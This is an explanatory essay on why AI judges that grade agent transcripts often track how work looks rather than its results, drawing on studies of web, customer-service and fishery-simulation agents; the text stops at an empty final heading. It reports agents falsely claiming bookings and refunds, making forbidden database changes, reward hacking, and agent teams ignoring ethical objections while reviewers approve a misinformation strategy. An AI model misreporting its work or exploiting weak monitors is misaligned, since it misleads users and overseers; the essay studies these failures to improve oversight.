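# The judge grounding problem: when an AI judge's criteria come apart from the outcomes they stand for

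## What does it mean for a judge to track outcomes?

AI agents are language models that use tools to search, send messages, edit files and sometimes spend money. Developers increasingly supervise an agent with a second language model, the judge, which reads a record of the agent's work and scores it against written criteria. The judge grounding problem is that these scores may depend on how the work looks rather than on its results. This is not an established term, and researchers mostly treat the same failures under narrower names, such as false success, over-crediting and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without achieving what the score's designers wanted it to measure.

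*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the simple example of an agent whose final message is "Your flight has been booked". The message is part of the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. The outcome is the state of the world after the run, which here means whether the database contains a reservation.

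An agent can report success when the task has failed or when it hasn't checked the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined thousands of simulated customer-service runs and gives the example of an airline agent that reported an updated reservation and a $686 refund when the database had no record of either. Of the 393 airline runs that failed, about 45% ended with a false claim of this sort. The share is approximate because Advani sorted the runs by phrases in the closing message, a method that matched human labels on 91.5% of a 200-run sample. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent never verified its flight booking but told the user that the booking was complete and entered both flights in the user's calendar as "confirmed".

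A judge of such a run might have a rubric, a set of written criteria, that asks whether the agent identified the customer, offered suitable flights and completed the booking. A prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents, is less specific. It tells the judge to be neutral, look for errors, decide whether the trajectory completes the instruction, and finish with a verdict of true or false. A judge that accepts the agent's closing message without checking it will pass a run that left the customer without a seat, which is a false pass. If developers use the verdict only to measure how good the agent is, a false pass makes the measurement less accurate. If they use it as a reward, the number that training pushes the agent to increase, a false pass also strengthens whatever behaviour produced the message.

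### Why developers use judges anyway

The obvious way to check a booking is to query the database. Where developers can run an executable check, a program that tests the result directly, they hardly need a judge for that part of the evaluation. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) explains why they often can't. Such checks may be slow or expensive, and in a live system the test itself can do damage, for example by issuing a real refund just to grade an agent. Other tasks have no such test. Anthropic points out that experts may disagree about whether a market survey is comprehensive, and a program can't settle that disagreement.

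People could read the trajectories instead, but according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human supervision stops scaling when an agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or when the work is outside the reviewer's expertise. A judge is cheaper and faster than a human grader, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes, and unlike a string match it can grade free-form text. Anthropic advises using deterministic checks where possible, model graders where necessary, and human graders sparingly, for validation.

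Judges are thus an everyday form of scalable oversight, the family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the difficulty with an office-cleaning robot. The designer wants the user to be happy with the office after inspecting it for a few hours. That takes too long to repeat for every training run, so training relies on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which track the real aim imperfectly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) set a harder goal of supervision that stays reliable once models reach broadly human-level performance and beyond. Researchers have proposed more elaborate schemes for this, such as debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a human judge, but *Comprehension Audits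 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Judges with rubrics are already in use. According to Anthropic, the video-editing company Descript grades its editing agent with a language model, using criteria from its product team, and has people recalibrate the grader periodically.

### The problem stated formally

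A trajectory t leads to an outcome w(t), which has some value U(w(t)) to the people the agent works for. In the booking case, U is 1 if the right reservation exists and 0 if it does not. The judge has no direct access to w(t). It receives a view v(t), which might be the whole trajectory or only the customer's request and the agent's last message, and returns a verdict J(v(t)).

A judge is grounded if its verdict changes when the outcome changes and stays the same when only the presentation changes. If two runs end with the same closing message but only one left a reservation in place, U differs, so J should differ too. J should be the same for two runs that both left the reservation in place, even if one signs off warmly and confidently and the other curtly, because U is the same. The judge grounding problem is to get J(v(t)) to follow U(w(t)) in both respects when the judge sees only v(t).

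No judge, however capable, can be reliably right about two runs that look identical to it but have different outcomes. Its input is the same both times, so its verdict is the same (or has the same probabilities, if it samples its answers at random). Suppose that 80 of every 100 runs ending in "Your flight has been booked" really leave a reservation. A judge that receives only that line is most accurate if it passes all 100. It is then right 80% of the time, but it passes all 20 failures.

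Quinn and colleagues use nearly the same set-up, with a programmatic reward from the test environment in place of U. This is a sensible choice for an experiment, but the two can differ, because U stands for what people want from the run and the reward may measure that well or badly. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in a standard benchmark because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution.

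"Grounding" has two older uses that are easy to confuse with this one. In philosophy and cognitive science, the symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols come to mean anything beyond their relations to other symbols. A judge could pass any test of understanding the word "reservation" and still have no way to learn whether a particular reservation exists. In work on search and question answering, an answer is "grounded" if retrieved text supports it. Anthropic also uses the word this way in its sample rubric for a refund agent, where one criterion is whether the response is grounded in the company's policy document. An agent could meet that criterion by quoting the policy accurately, even if it never issued the refund.

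### Criterion, view and timing

The link between J and U can break because the rubric names the wrong thing. Suppose the booking rubric asks whether the agent "clearly confirmed the booking to the customer". An agent can meet this criterion without having made the booking, and a more careful judge would still pass it because the criterion itself is wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a cruder example, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for using bleach because busy cleaners use more of it. The robot may then pour the bleach down the drain. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. The risk grows when developers train agents against the judge.

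In other cases the rubric is right but the judge isn't shown the deciding fact, as when it must say whether the booking exists and receives only the conversation. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used a simulated support desk to measure what happens then. Mohammadi took correct scripted runs, inserted one fault into each copy, and kept the original for comparison. In 75 of the faulty copies, the agent refunded the wrong amount while its reply still stated the right one. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 73% of these. But where Mohammadi had verdicts on both the faulty run and its fault-free original, the judge flagged the originals just as often, so it wasn't detecting the fault. This mismatch is somewhat artificial, since a live agent in the same tests stated the amount it had really refunded in 20 replies out of 20. Even so, a count of caught failures means little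 without the judge's flag rate on matching successes.

The consequence may also come after the verdict. Suppose the reservation is in the database when the judge runs, but the airline cancels it at midnight because the payment never cleared. The judge had the right question and every available record, but the cancellation had not happened yet. *RLHS* (2025) finds the same problem in the training of advice chatbots, where users rate the conversation before they learn whether the advice helped them. This gives the chatbot an incentive to raise users' expectations instead of improving its advice. The delay is even longer with shared resources, such as a fishery where every catch passes inspection but the fish stock collapses years later.

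The distinction between these three problems matters because fixing one does not fix the others. Database access lets the judge see what happened, but it doesn't change a rubric that scores polite confirmation. A judge with a better rubric still can't observe a cancellation that happens next month.

Judges also make mistakes when they have the right rubric and the deciding fact. Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step. It caught every fault that had left the agent's reply unchanged and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but it flagged only 9 of 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise.

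### What false passes do to a success rate

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and 50 of them succeed. The judge passes 48 of the successes and 10 of the failures, so the measured success rate is 58%, while the true rate is 50%.

The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that the judge fails, here 2 out of 50, or 4%. The judge is right on 88 of the 100 runs. None of these figures can replace another. If the judge had wrongly failed 10 successful runs instead of 2, it would have reported the correct success rate, 50%, while misjudging 20 runs.

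The size of the distortion depends on the agent's true success rate. If p is that rate, f the judge's false-pass rate and m its false-fail rate, the measured success rate is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. With this judge's error rates, a weak agent that succeeds 10% of the time is measured at 27.6%, and a strong one that succeeds 90% of the time is measured at 88.4%. The judge greatly overstates the weak agent's success rate because that agent fails more often, which leaves more failures to be wrongly passed. It slightly understates the strong agent's. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 combinations of judging method and underlying model, and found that less accurate judges gave larger errors in the estimated success rate.

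Quinn and colleagues argue that the false-pass rate matters more than overall accuracy, because a false pass lets a broken agent ship, while a false fail only causes a retry. This seems right for choosing which agent to release, but less so once an agent has acted in the world. If a judge wrongly fails an agent that has already bought a customer's ticket, the retry may buy a second one.

### Why agreement with people is a different test

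Developers usually validate a judge by comparing it with human raters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that strong judges such as GPT-4 matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Agreement with human raters is a reasonable standard for chat replies, because much of what the developer wants to know is whether people like the reply.

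Agreement with human raters is a weaker standard for the booking. Two reviewers who read the same transcript as the judge may well pass the run too, giving perfect agreement even though there is no reservation. In the notation above, a human rating is another function of the same v(t), so its match with J shows that the judge tracks U only to the extent that the human rating does. Human raters can also have the timing problem, as in the *RLHS* example, where users rate too early.

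Agreement among several judges is even weaker evidence that they track outcomes. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built on riddles from many cultures, shared about two-thirds of their errors. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 answers, and all four erred towards leniency. One was too lenient in 16 cases and too harsh in only one. A majority vote doesn't remove an error that most of the voters make. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 for the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning, where 1 is perfect agreement), but each judge correlated only weakly with the human average. Because the humans agreed so little, their average is an unreliable reference, and we can't tell from the weak correlation whether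 the judges or the humans were closer to the truth.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among people as the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective rubrics. This is fair when human opinion is the only standard. When a question has a factual answer, agreement among people limits how closely a scorer can match them, but not how accurate it can be. A judge with access to the database could be more accurate than any number of people reading the transcript.

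In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues had non-experts answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chat assistant, then scored the answers against a key that the participants could not consult. The assisted participants beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The samples were small, with 100 questions per task and four participants on each after the researchers set aside one unusually strong performer from each group. But the key let the researchers show that the supervision had produced more correct answers, which they could not have established by asking participants how convinced they felt.

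## How can a shared resource collapse while every action passes the judge?

A single run produces a flight booking, so a judge with database access can check it by looking up one reservation. Other outcomes, such as the state of a commons, depend on what many agents do together. A commons is a shared resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, that renews itself but that its users can jointly exhaust.

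AI systems already share resources that behave like this. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, mention web crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and knocked some of them offline. They also describe a hypothetical online service shared by many AI assistants, each working for a different user. If too many assistants used it heavily, it would slow down for everyone, but each assistant's log would contain only ordinary requests.

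### The GovSim fishery

Much of the research on how AI agents share resources starts from GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with three scenarios, the simplest of which is a fishery. Five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tons. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then all fish at once. If they together ask for more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish at random, unit by unit, until none remain. The agents then see what everyone caught and can discuss it. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. A run counts as a survival if the fishery lasts twelve months.

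If the lake holds S tons and the agents take H tons between them, the remaining S − H tons double to 2(S − H). The stock doesn't shrink as long as 2(S − H) is at least S, so the largest sustainable catch is S/2. The agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each if there are five of them.

### A constructed example with a judge

GovSim measures success by the fish stock and has no judge. Suppose a developer adds one that reads a single agent's requested catch and its reason for the request. Under the rubric, a request passes if the catch is modest, equals the share the agents agreed on, and comes with an explanation. Every month, every agent requests 12 tons and writes that this is the agreed equal share and that it needs the income to cover its costs. The judge correctly passes each request under this rubric.

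Four agents sharing the lake take 48 tons. The remaining 52 would double to 104, but the cap limits the stock to 100, so the agents can go on like this forever. With a fifth agent who behaves like the others, the stock changes as follows.

| Month | Stock at the start (tons) | Total catch | Left after fishing | Stock after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
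| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

In the third month the agents ask for 60 tons from a lake that holds 40, so they get about 8 tons each. The judge has passed all 15 requests, and each agent ends up with about 32 tons in total. At 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 tons over the year.

For both lakes, the judge receives the number 12 and the same explanation. The text doesn't include whether the agent is one of four or one of five, so no score based only on one agent's action and words can distinguish the lake that stays full from the one that empties. If the judge also sees what each agent received, the two records first differ in month three, when the five agents get 8 tons each instead of 12 and no fish are left.

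A stricter limit on each catch does not reliably prevent collapse, because the safe catch depends on how many agents are fishing. If the rubric fails any catch above 10 tons, five agents can fish a full lake safely. But six agents taking 10 tons each take 60 tons, and the lake empties in month three, just as before. With only four agents, the same rule fails a 12-ton catch that does no harm.

The limit also works only if the lake is exactly full. Suppose a little pollution kills one ton of fish, and the five agents keep taking their permitted combined catch of 50 tons a month. The shortfall doubles every month, so the stock falls from 99 tons to 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, and in the seventh month the agents take all that is left. Every catch is within the limit. A quota can therefore protect a commons only if someone keeps recalculating it from the current stock and the number of users. Piatti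 and colleagues suggest such sudden changes as a future test for the agents, and they would be just as difficult for a judge with a fixed rule.

### What changes if the judge sees the stock

Suppose next that the judge can read the stock before each verdict, and its rubric allows each agent to catch up to 12% of it. The limit now tightens as the fish become scarcer, but five agents catching 12% each still take 60% of the fish. The remaining 40% doubles to 80% of the stock at the start of the month, so the stock shrinks by a fifth every month while every catch stays within the limit.

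This decline is slower and harder to notice. After twelve months the lake still holds about 7 tons, and each agent has caught about 56 tons, less than half of what it would have caught with restraint. By GovSim's definition this run survives, because the stock hasn't fallen below 5 tons. It would do so two months later, so even a direct check of the outcome can give a false pass if it comes too early.

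A single reading of the stock doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the lake holds 80 tons and an agent takes 9.6 tons, exactly 12%. With five such agents, the lake is declining and will hold 64 tons next month; with four, it is recovering and will hold about 83. The judge's input is again the same in both cases, even though it now includes the stock. To tell the two lakes apart, the judge needs the trend, or the number of agents and the growth rate from which to calculate it.

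The judge still can't use the trend to decide which catch to fail, since all five are equal. Failing one of them also wouldn't do much good. In the example with fixed 12-ton catches, the lake still empties in month three if one agent cuts its catch to 10 tons. An agent acting alone would have to cut its catch to 2 tons to save the lake. The harm comes from the total catch, so someone has to divide a safe total into shares before a judge can assess individual catches against it.

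In one of the three games that Willis and colleagues use, a common-pool game, a judge could safely check one action at a time because the designers defined restraint in terms of the stock and the number of players. Each player can extract either a restrained share, which is the stock divided by twice the number of players, or twice that amount. If everyone shows restraint, the group takes half the stock and the resource fully recovers.

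### What experiments have found

None of the following experiments shows the exact failure in the constructed example, where a judge passes each agent's action while the shared stock collapses. Some produced a collapse without using a judge, and one compared a judge's verdicts with another judge's labels.

GovSim is now mainly of historical interest, because Piatti and colleagues tested the models of early 2024. Most of them emptied the resource in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 53% of runs across the three scenarios, and in all five of its fishery runs. Many of the failures were crude. Five agents who empty a full lake in a month take 20 tons each on average, and a judge with any reasonable idea of a modest catch would object.

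The GovSim results show how a plausible criterion can miss a collapse. One GovSim measure is equality, scored from 0 to 100 by how evenly the agents shared the total catch. In the fishery, groups of Llama-2-70B agents scored 100 and groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents scored 97, though both emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Groups of GPT-4o agents, whose lake always survived, scored 98. A judge that rewarded equal shares would have given nearly the same score to the groups that emptied the lake and the groups that preserved it.

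Another measure, over-usage, is the percentage of individual catches above the sustainable level. It is a better criterion than the constructed judge's because the researchers calculate it from the actual stock. Even so, Llama-3-8B, which emptied the lake in the first month of every run, had a lower over-usage score (21%) than Qwen-110B (29%), which kept the lake from collapsing for 6.6 months on average and for the full year in two of five runs. With only five runs per model, the difference in over-usage may be chance. But the difference in survival is large, and the over-usage scores don't reflect it. Over-usage leaves out how far each catch exceeds the sustainable level, and one enormous catch can do more damage than several slightly excessive ones.

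The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) behaved more like those in the constructed example. Four copies of one model each manage the electricity supply of a user who both produces and consumes power. Each user needs 10 kWh at night and has 7.25 kWh to spare during the day, which leaves 2.75 kWh to find elsewhere. The obvious source is a shared reserve, which regrows fastest when it is half full. Each agent's instructions are to keep its own supply going. They include a warning that heavy use of the reserve can reduce future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve it. The agents can see the state of the reserve, but they can't communicate or see what the others have drawn.

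The experiment kept total demand at 11 kWh a round and varied how fast the reserve regrew. When its fastest regrowth matched or exceeded demand, agents from all three model families kept the reserve at a healthy level. When the fastest regrowth was only 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 runs at a low reasoning setting drained the reserve almost completely. This was avoidable, because a policy calculated for a single planner acting for all four users under the same rules sustained the reserve, for example by switching off some flexible demand.

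The individual requests were small. Over the first twelve rounds, the GPT-5.4-mini agents together asked for only 4% more than the reserve's fastest regrowth. That is about 2.4 kWh per agent per night, less than the 2.75 kWh each needed, yet all ten of their runs emptied the reserve. The harm also came late. In every model family, users had to buy more than 93% of their backup grid power in the second half of the run. Training agents to optimise only over short horizons, which some researchers propose as a safeguard against reward hacking, would not prevent this kind of harm, which builds up from many short-sighted decisions.

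Each agent submitted a short justification with its request. The constructed judge reads exactly this material, but the experiment had no judge. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that evaluating isolated responses would miss the failure. The size of the requests makes this very plausible, but they argued it from the experiment's design and did not test it.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) adapted GovSim's simulated fishing lake for groups of 4 to 20 agents, each of which could catch up to 100 fish a round from an initial stock of 3,000. Half the agents were bad actors. Some were models fine-tuned on unrelated harmful data, such as bad advice and insecure code, and others were prompted to win at all costs. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules. In the simplest version, any report removed the accused from the lake. In the other versions,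 a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ruled on whether reports were valid.

This judge had a good criterion but limited information. Its five norms came from the code of conduct for fisheries of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and the first was to fish in ways that maintain fish populations for the long term. The judge received the norms, the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds, and the reporter's reason. This input included the fish stock and the number of agents only if a message or a report mentioned them.

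Under the study's growth rule, the lake can replace at most 225 fish a round. Four agents who catch 50 fish each take 200, and the stock settles at about 2,200 before each harvest. Twenty agents who catch 50 each take 1,000, and they empty the lake in the fourth round. Three rounds of 50-fish catches look the same in the record of actions in both cases, though they are sustainable only with four agents. The judge therefore has to apply a norm about the long-term health of the fish without the facts it needs to determine whether the norm has been broken.

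Ye and Steinhardt did not test such a pair. They measured how well each version removed rule-breakers and spared everyone else, on a scale where removing agents at random scores 1. With fine-tuned bad actors, the simple version with a judge scored 3.76 in the fishery. When prompts explicitly told the bad actors to use reports as a weapon, it scored 0.92. A version that gave each agent a reputation, and lowered it more steeply with each false report, raised this to 2.23. The reputation draws on evidence from many rounds, but that evidence is about how reliable the agents are, not the state of the lake.

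The labels behind these scores also came from a model, GPT-5-mini, which read each agent's recent actions and reasoning and decided whether the agent had broken a norm. A more expensive judge agreed with it on 81–89% of agents, depending on the environment. The scores therefore measure how closely enforcement followed a larger judge's reading of the norms. An enforcement system could score well and still let the fish run out if both judges overlooked the same modest catches.

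### Votes and reviewers in place of a judge

Other experiments leave enforcement to the agents. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents vote on a norm for how much each should harvest. They can then inspect a random peer and decide from context whether to punish it. This resembles a judge that checks each catch against a cap, and its success also depends on whether the cap suits the stock and the size of the group. But the agents vote again every round, so they have a chance to correct the cap.

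*Restitution Over Deterrence* deals with a greedier offender. In a standard fishing scenario, a single adversarial agent drove the stock to zero within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the others. When a majority vote could return the offender's catch to the lake immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Expelling the offender or returning the fish later worked less well.

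Unlike in the constructed example, a single catch nearly emptied the lake here, so a judge of individual actions could probably have flagged it as excessive. The remedy is still relevant because restitution puts the fish back, which merely recording that the catch failed the judge's check would not do. In the constructed example, however, a vote of this kind would have no obvious target, since all five agents take the same amount.

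Agents can also write rules for the whole group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), they propose laws as short computer programs, vote on them, and then fish under the ones that pass. The laws can directly change catch limits and penalties, so nobody has to judge whether a catch was reasonable. When fish were abundant, self-government raised by 22.5 percentage points the share of runs in which the whole community survived. The advantage disappeared when fish were so scarce that not everyone could live. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down.

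A related failure can occur without a shared resource. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents in different roles on the same tasks. Ten tasks asked for business proposals in situations where the profitable course could be harmful, and two asked for software. A model judge scored the proposals from 0 to 1 on business value and on ethics, defined as adherence to the published principles for Claude models. Teams built from Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics.

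The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split the work into narrow pieces, such as financial projections or web searches, and the agents assigned to them did not consider the ethics of the whole. When some agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then dropped them from later emails. In the software teams, each coding agent needed a colleague's approval for its work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In one run, the task was to recommend news articles that would attract many views, and an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation. Its reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without comment.

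Unlike the judge at the lake, this reviewer could have found the problem, since both agents were working on the same code. The study also shows the benefit of judging the whole product. The model judge that read the finished proposals detected the difference between teams and single agents, as did human raters who were asked what each of 74 proposals would do if carried out. For the software, the researchers ran it and measured results such as the share of misinformation among the recommended articles.

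The gap varied by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 for the business proposals and almost vanished for a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, but it stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. The GPT models showed no consistent gap.

### Are the agents to blame?

One objection is that the agents are at fault for overfishing, not the judge, and that agents who reasoned better would take less. GovSim offers some evidence for this view. Piatti and colleagues tested how often each model chose a sustainable catch when deciding alone, and differences in this skill accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' resources survived.

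They also tried adding a sentence to each agent's memory stating the most that every agent could catch without shrinking the stock. On average, this extended survival by four months, but the benefit varied by scenario. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku went from emptying the lake in the first month to lasting the full year in every run, while in a river pollution scenario it lasted only 2.2 months with the added sentence.

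More reasoning doesn't reliably produce more restraint. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated their harshest condition with a higher reasoning setting and measured how far, on average, the reserve fell below the level at which it regrows fastest. The shortfall dropped from 46% to 10% for Gemini but did not improve for GPT or Grok.

It also isn't always clear what an individual agent should have done differently. The agents in the energy experiment couldn't see one another's draws, and an agent at the constructed lake that cuts its catch to 10 tons loses income without saving any fish. But even if the objection is right and the agents are entirely at fault, the judge still passed them, so the developer doesn't find out. The judge would also pass them if they were blameless and the lake collapsed because another boat arrived that none of them could have known about. It gives the same verdicts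 when the lake thrives, so a supervisor that sees only individual actions can't detect the collapse, whoever is to blame.

A developer might instead inspect the agents before deployment. Willis and colleagues had language models write a strategy for each game and then turn it into code, so that a person could read it and reject it if it looked dangerous. A strategy is more informative than a single catch because it shows what the agent would do as the stock fell. But the outcome also depends on the strategies the other agents use. They simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude was earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total welfare was low. Someone who approved each strategy separately would not know what mixture users would eventually choose.

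The sentence that helped the GovSim agents would also help the judge. If the judge knew that the five-agent lake would shrink when everyone took more than 10 tons, it could fail a 12-ton catch even if the agent explained it politely. But in GovSim, the program calculates this limit from the true state of the lake. At a real fishery, someone would have to count the fish and the boats every season, and the accuracy of the judge's verdicts would be limited by the accuracy of those counts.

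## How often do judges misread what an agent achieved?

In the lake case, the judge lacked the facts that decided the outcome. Most tasks that developers give agents are more like the flight booking, with one agent, one run and a record that often shows the outcome. Researchers have tested judges on such tasks in two ways. One is to collect runs with known outcomes and count how often the judge gets them wrong. The other is to change the outcome, or the evidence for it, and see whether the verdict changes.

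Counting a judge's errors against known outcomes is simpler than intervening on the outcome, and it gives the false-pass and false-fail rates directly. But the count can miss a judge that is right for the wrong reason. If agents usually sound confident when they succeed and hesitant when they fail, a judge that responds only to tone will match most of the known outcomes. An intervention that changes the outcome but not the tone can show that the judge relies on tone.

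### Web agents and expert labels

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 runs by agents that operate a web browser. Four models attempted 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks. The tasks included buying products, posting on forums and updating records in office software. Six experts on web agents then used the screenshots, the actions and the agents' stated reasoning to decide whether each run had succeeded. Where two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed 89.3% of the time, so the labels are good but not perfect.

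For each of the 12 judges, about 30% or more of the runs it passed had actually failed (a precision of 70% or less). The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, also rejected 17% of the runs that had succeeded.

Precision depends partly on how often the agents succeed, so it differs from the false-pass rate, which is the share of failed runs that the judge passes. The published figures are enough to calculate the false-pass rate for three of the benchmarks. In the test portion of WebArena, the experts counted 119 successes in the agents' 310 runs. The GPT-4o judge passed 151 runs, including 106 of the successes. It therefore passed 45 of the 191 failures (24%) and failed 13 of the 119 successes (11%). On VisualWebArena, where the tasks depend on images, it passed 20% of the failures and failed 14% of the successes. On WorkArena++, which has longer office tasks, it passed 6% of the failures but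 failed 44% of the successes.

The judge's precision was 63% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, even though it was lenient on one benchmark and harsh on the other. A developer who looked only at precision would think it equally good at both.

The errors also differed by agent, which makes them hard to correct with a single adjustment. On WebArena, the judge overstated Llama's success rate by 5 percentage points and Qwen's by 19. As a result, the judge scored the Qwen agent slightly above the GPT-4o agent, though the experts had rated the GPT-4o agent 9 points higher. The benchmarks' automatic checks also made errors, failing 44% of the runs that the experts accepted.

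### Customer service and forbidden changes

In tau2-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy and can change records in a database. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran two GPT-4.1 models on 90 of the benchmark's airline and retail tasks, for 2,160 runs in total. The benchmark scores each run by comparing the final database with the correct one. Im compared these scores with the verdicts of a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which saw the conversation and the tool calls but not the policy or the correct answer.

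The judge and the benchmark agreed on only 56.2% of runs because the judge was lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, a false-pass rate of 92%. It failed 17 of the 1,153 runs that the benchmark passed, or about 1.5%. Inconsistency doesn't explain the disagreement, since the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a run twice.

The benchmark can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs without seeing the automatic verdicts, then settled their disagreements. The judge did no better against these labels. Im reports that, on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%. By these labels, the agent had failed in about 43% of runs, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the failures and failed roughly 3% of the successes.

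The most worrying false passes were on what Im calls premature commitments, where the agent makes a database change that the policy forbids. In one run, the agent cancels a reservation at a customer's request even though the policy doesn't allow it, the conversation ends pleasantly, and the judge passes the run. The two labellers confirmed 11 premature commitments. The judge passed all 11, as did a version of it given the full policy document, while the benchmark's scoring failed them all. The labellers had agreed on 10 of these cases before discussing them, so the result doesn't depend on disputed labels.

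The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but missing all 11 cases is a clear failure. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had occurred. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, because the rule requires advance information about whether a change is due. The rule also can't detect whether a change was made correctly, so it passed all 25 labelled runs in which the agent made an expected change wrongly or at the wrong time.

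### Planting the fault

Mohammadi planted the faults in the support-desk test, so it needed no human labels. The full test has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. The faults include the wrong refunds and invented promises mentioned earlier, refunds made without an eligibility check, and runs that stop before the work is done. Three of the judges produced very different mixes of errors. The labels 14B and 8B give model size in billions of parameters.

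| Judge | Faulty runs passed (of 300) | Clean runs failed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model, sees only the request and the reply | 116 | 33 |
| 14B model, sees the full record and checks each step | 43 | 0 |
| 8B model, sees the full record and checks each step | 3 | 100 |

The 8B judge has by far the lowest false-pass rate, but it is useless because it marked all but three of the 400 runs as failures. A developer who compared judges only by how many faults they caught would have chosen it.

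Mohammadi therefore takes the share of faulty copies that a judge flags and subtracts the share of clean originals that it flags. The result is 0 for a judge that can't tell the two apart and 1 for a perfect judge. The 8B judge scored −0.01. The judge that saw only the reply scored 0.16, even though it had flagged 61% of the faulty runs, and the 14B judge with the full record scored 0.83.

The raw count is also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, it flagged 20% to 26% of the faults that don't show in the reply, down from 34% to 76%, depending on the type of fault. The judge had the same input in both runs, and that input gave it no way to detect these faults.

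Planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi also had a language model drive the agent for 60 runs, and automatic checks flagged 13 of them, all because the agent had stopped too early. The judge with the full record caught only 6 of the 13, though the same set-up caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. The runs it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, which the planted versions never did. The comparison is only suggestive because the same model acted as agent and judge, but a judge's score on planted faults is probably best read as an upper estimate of how well it catches natural ones.

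### What the judge is asked

These error rates all depend on what counts as success. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) took 300 AgentRewardBench tasks that both a Qwen agent and a Claude agent had attempted. They gave several judges the same saved runs and evidence under two instructions. Under one, the judge had to predict whether the agent had really succeeded, choosing the likelier answer if the record didn't settle it. Under the other, the judge had to decide whether the record supported completion.

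With a judge model called Astra, Claude's lead over Qwen fell from 8.33 percentage points under the first instruction to 1.33 under the second. A ranking would not have shown this change, because Claude stayed ahead. The lead also shrank in the four other combinations of judge and evidence, by 1.2 to 3.7 points, though in two of them the change could be due to chance.

The lead shrank because Claude's runs more often left the outcome unclear. When Wang and colleagues allowed Astra to answer "unresolved", it did so for 23% of Claude's runs and 13% of Qwen's. The prediction instruction lets the judge count unclear runs as successes, and the other instruction does not.

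The experts' labels put Claude 10.67 points ahead, while the benchmarks' automatic checks put it only 0.67 points ahead. The smaller lead is not necessarily the true one. A judge that passes a successful but poorly documented run is right if asked only whether the run succeeded, but wrong if the documentation also counts. A false-pass rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the question the judge had to answer.

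### Moving the evidence

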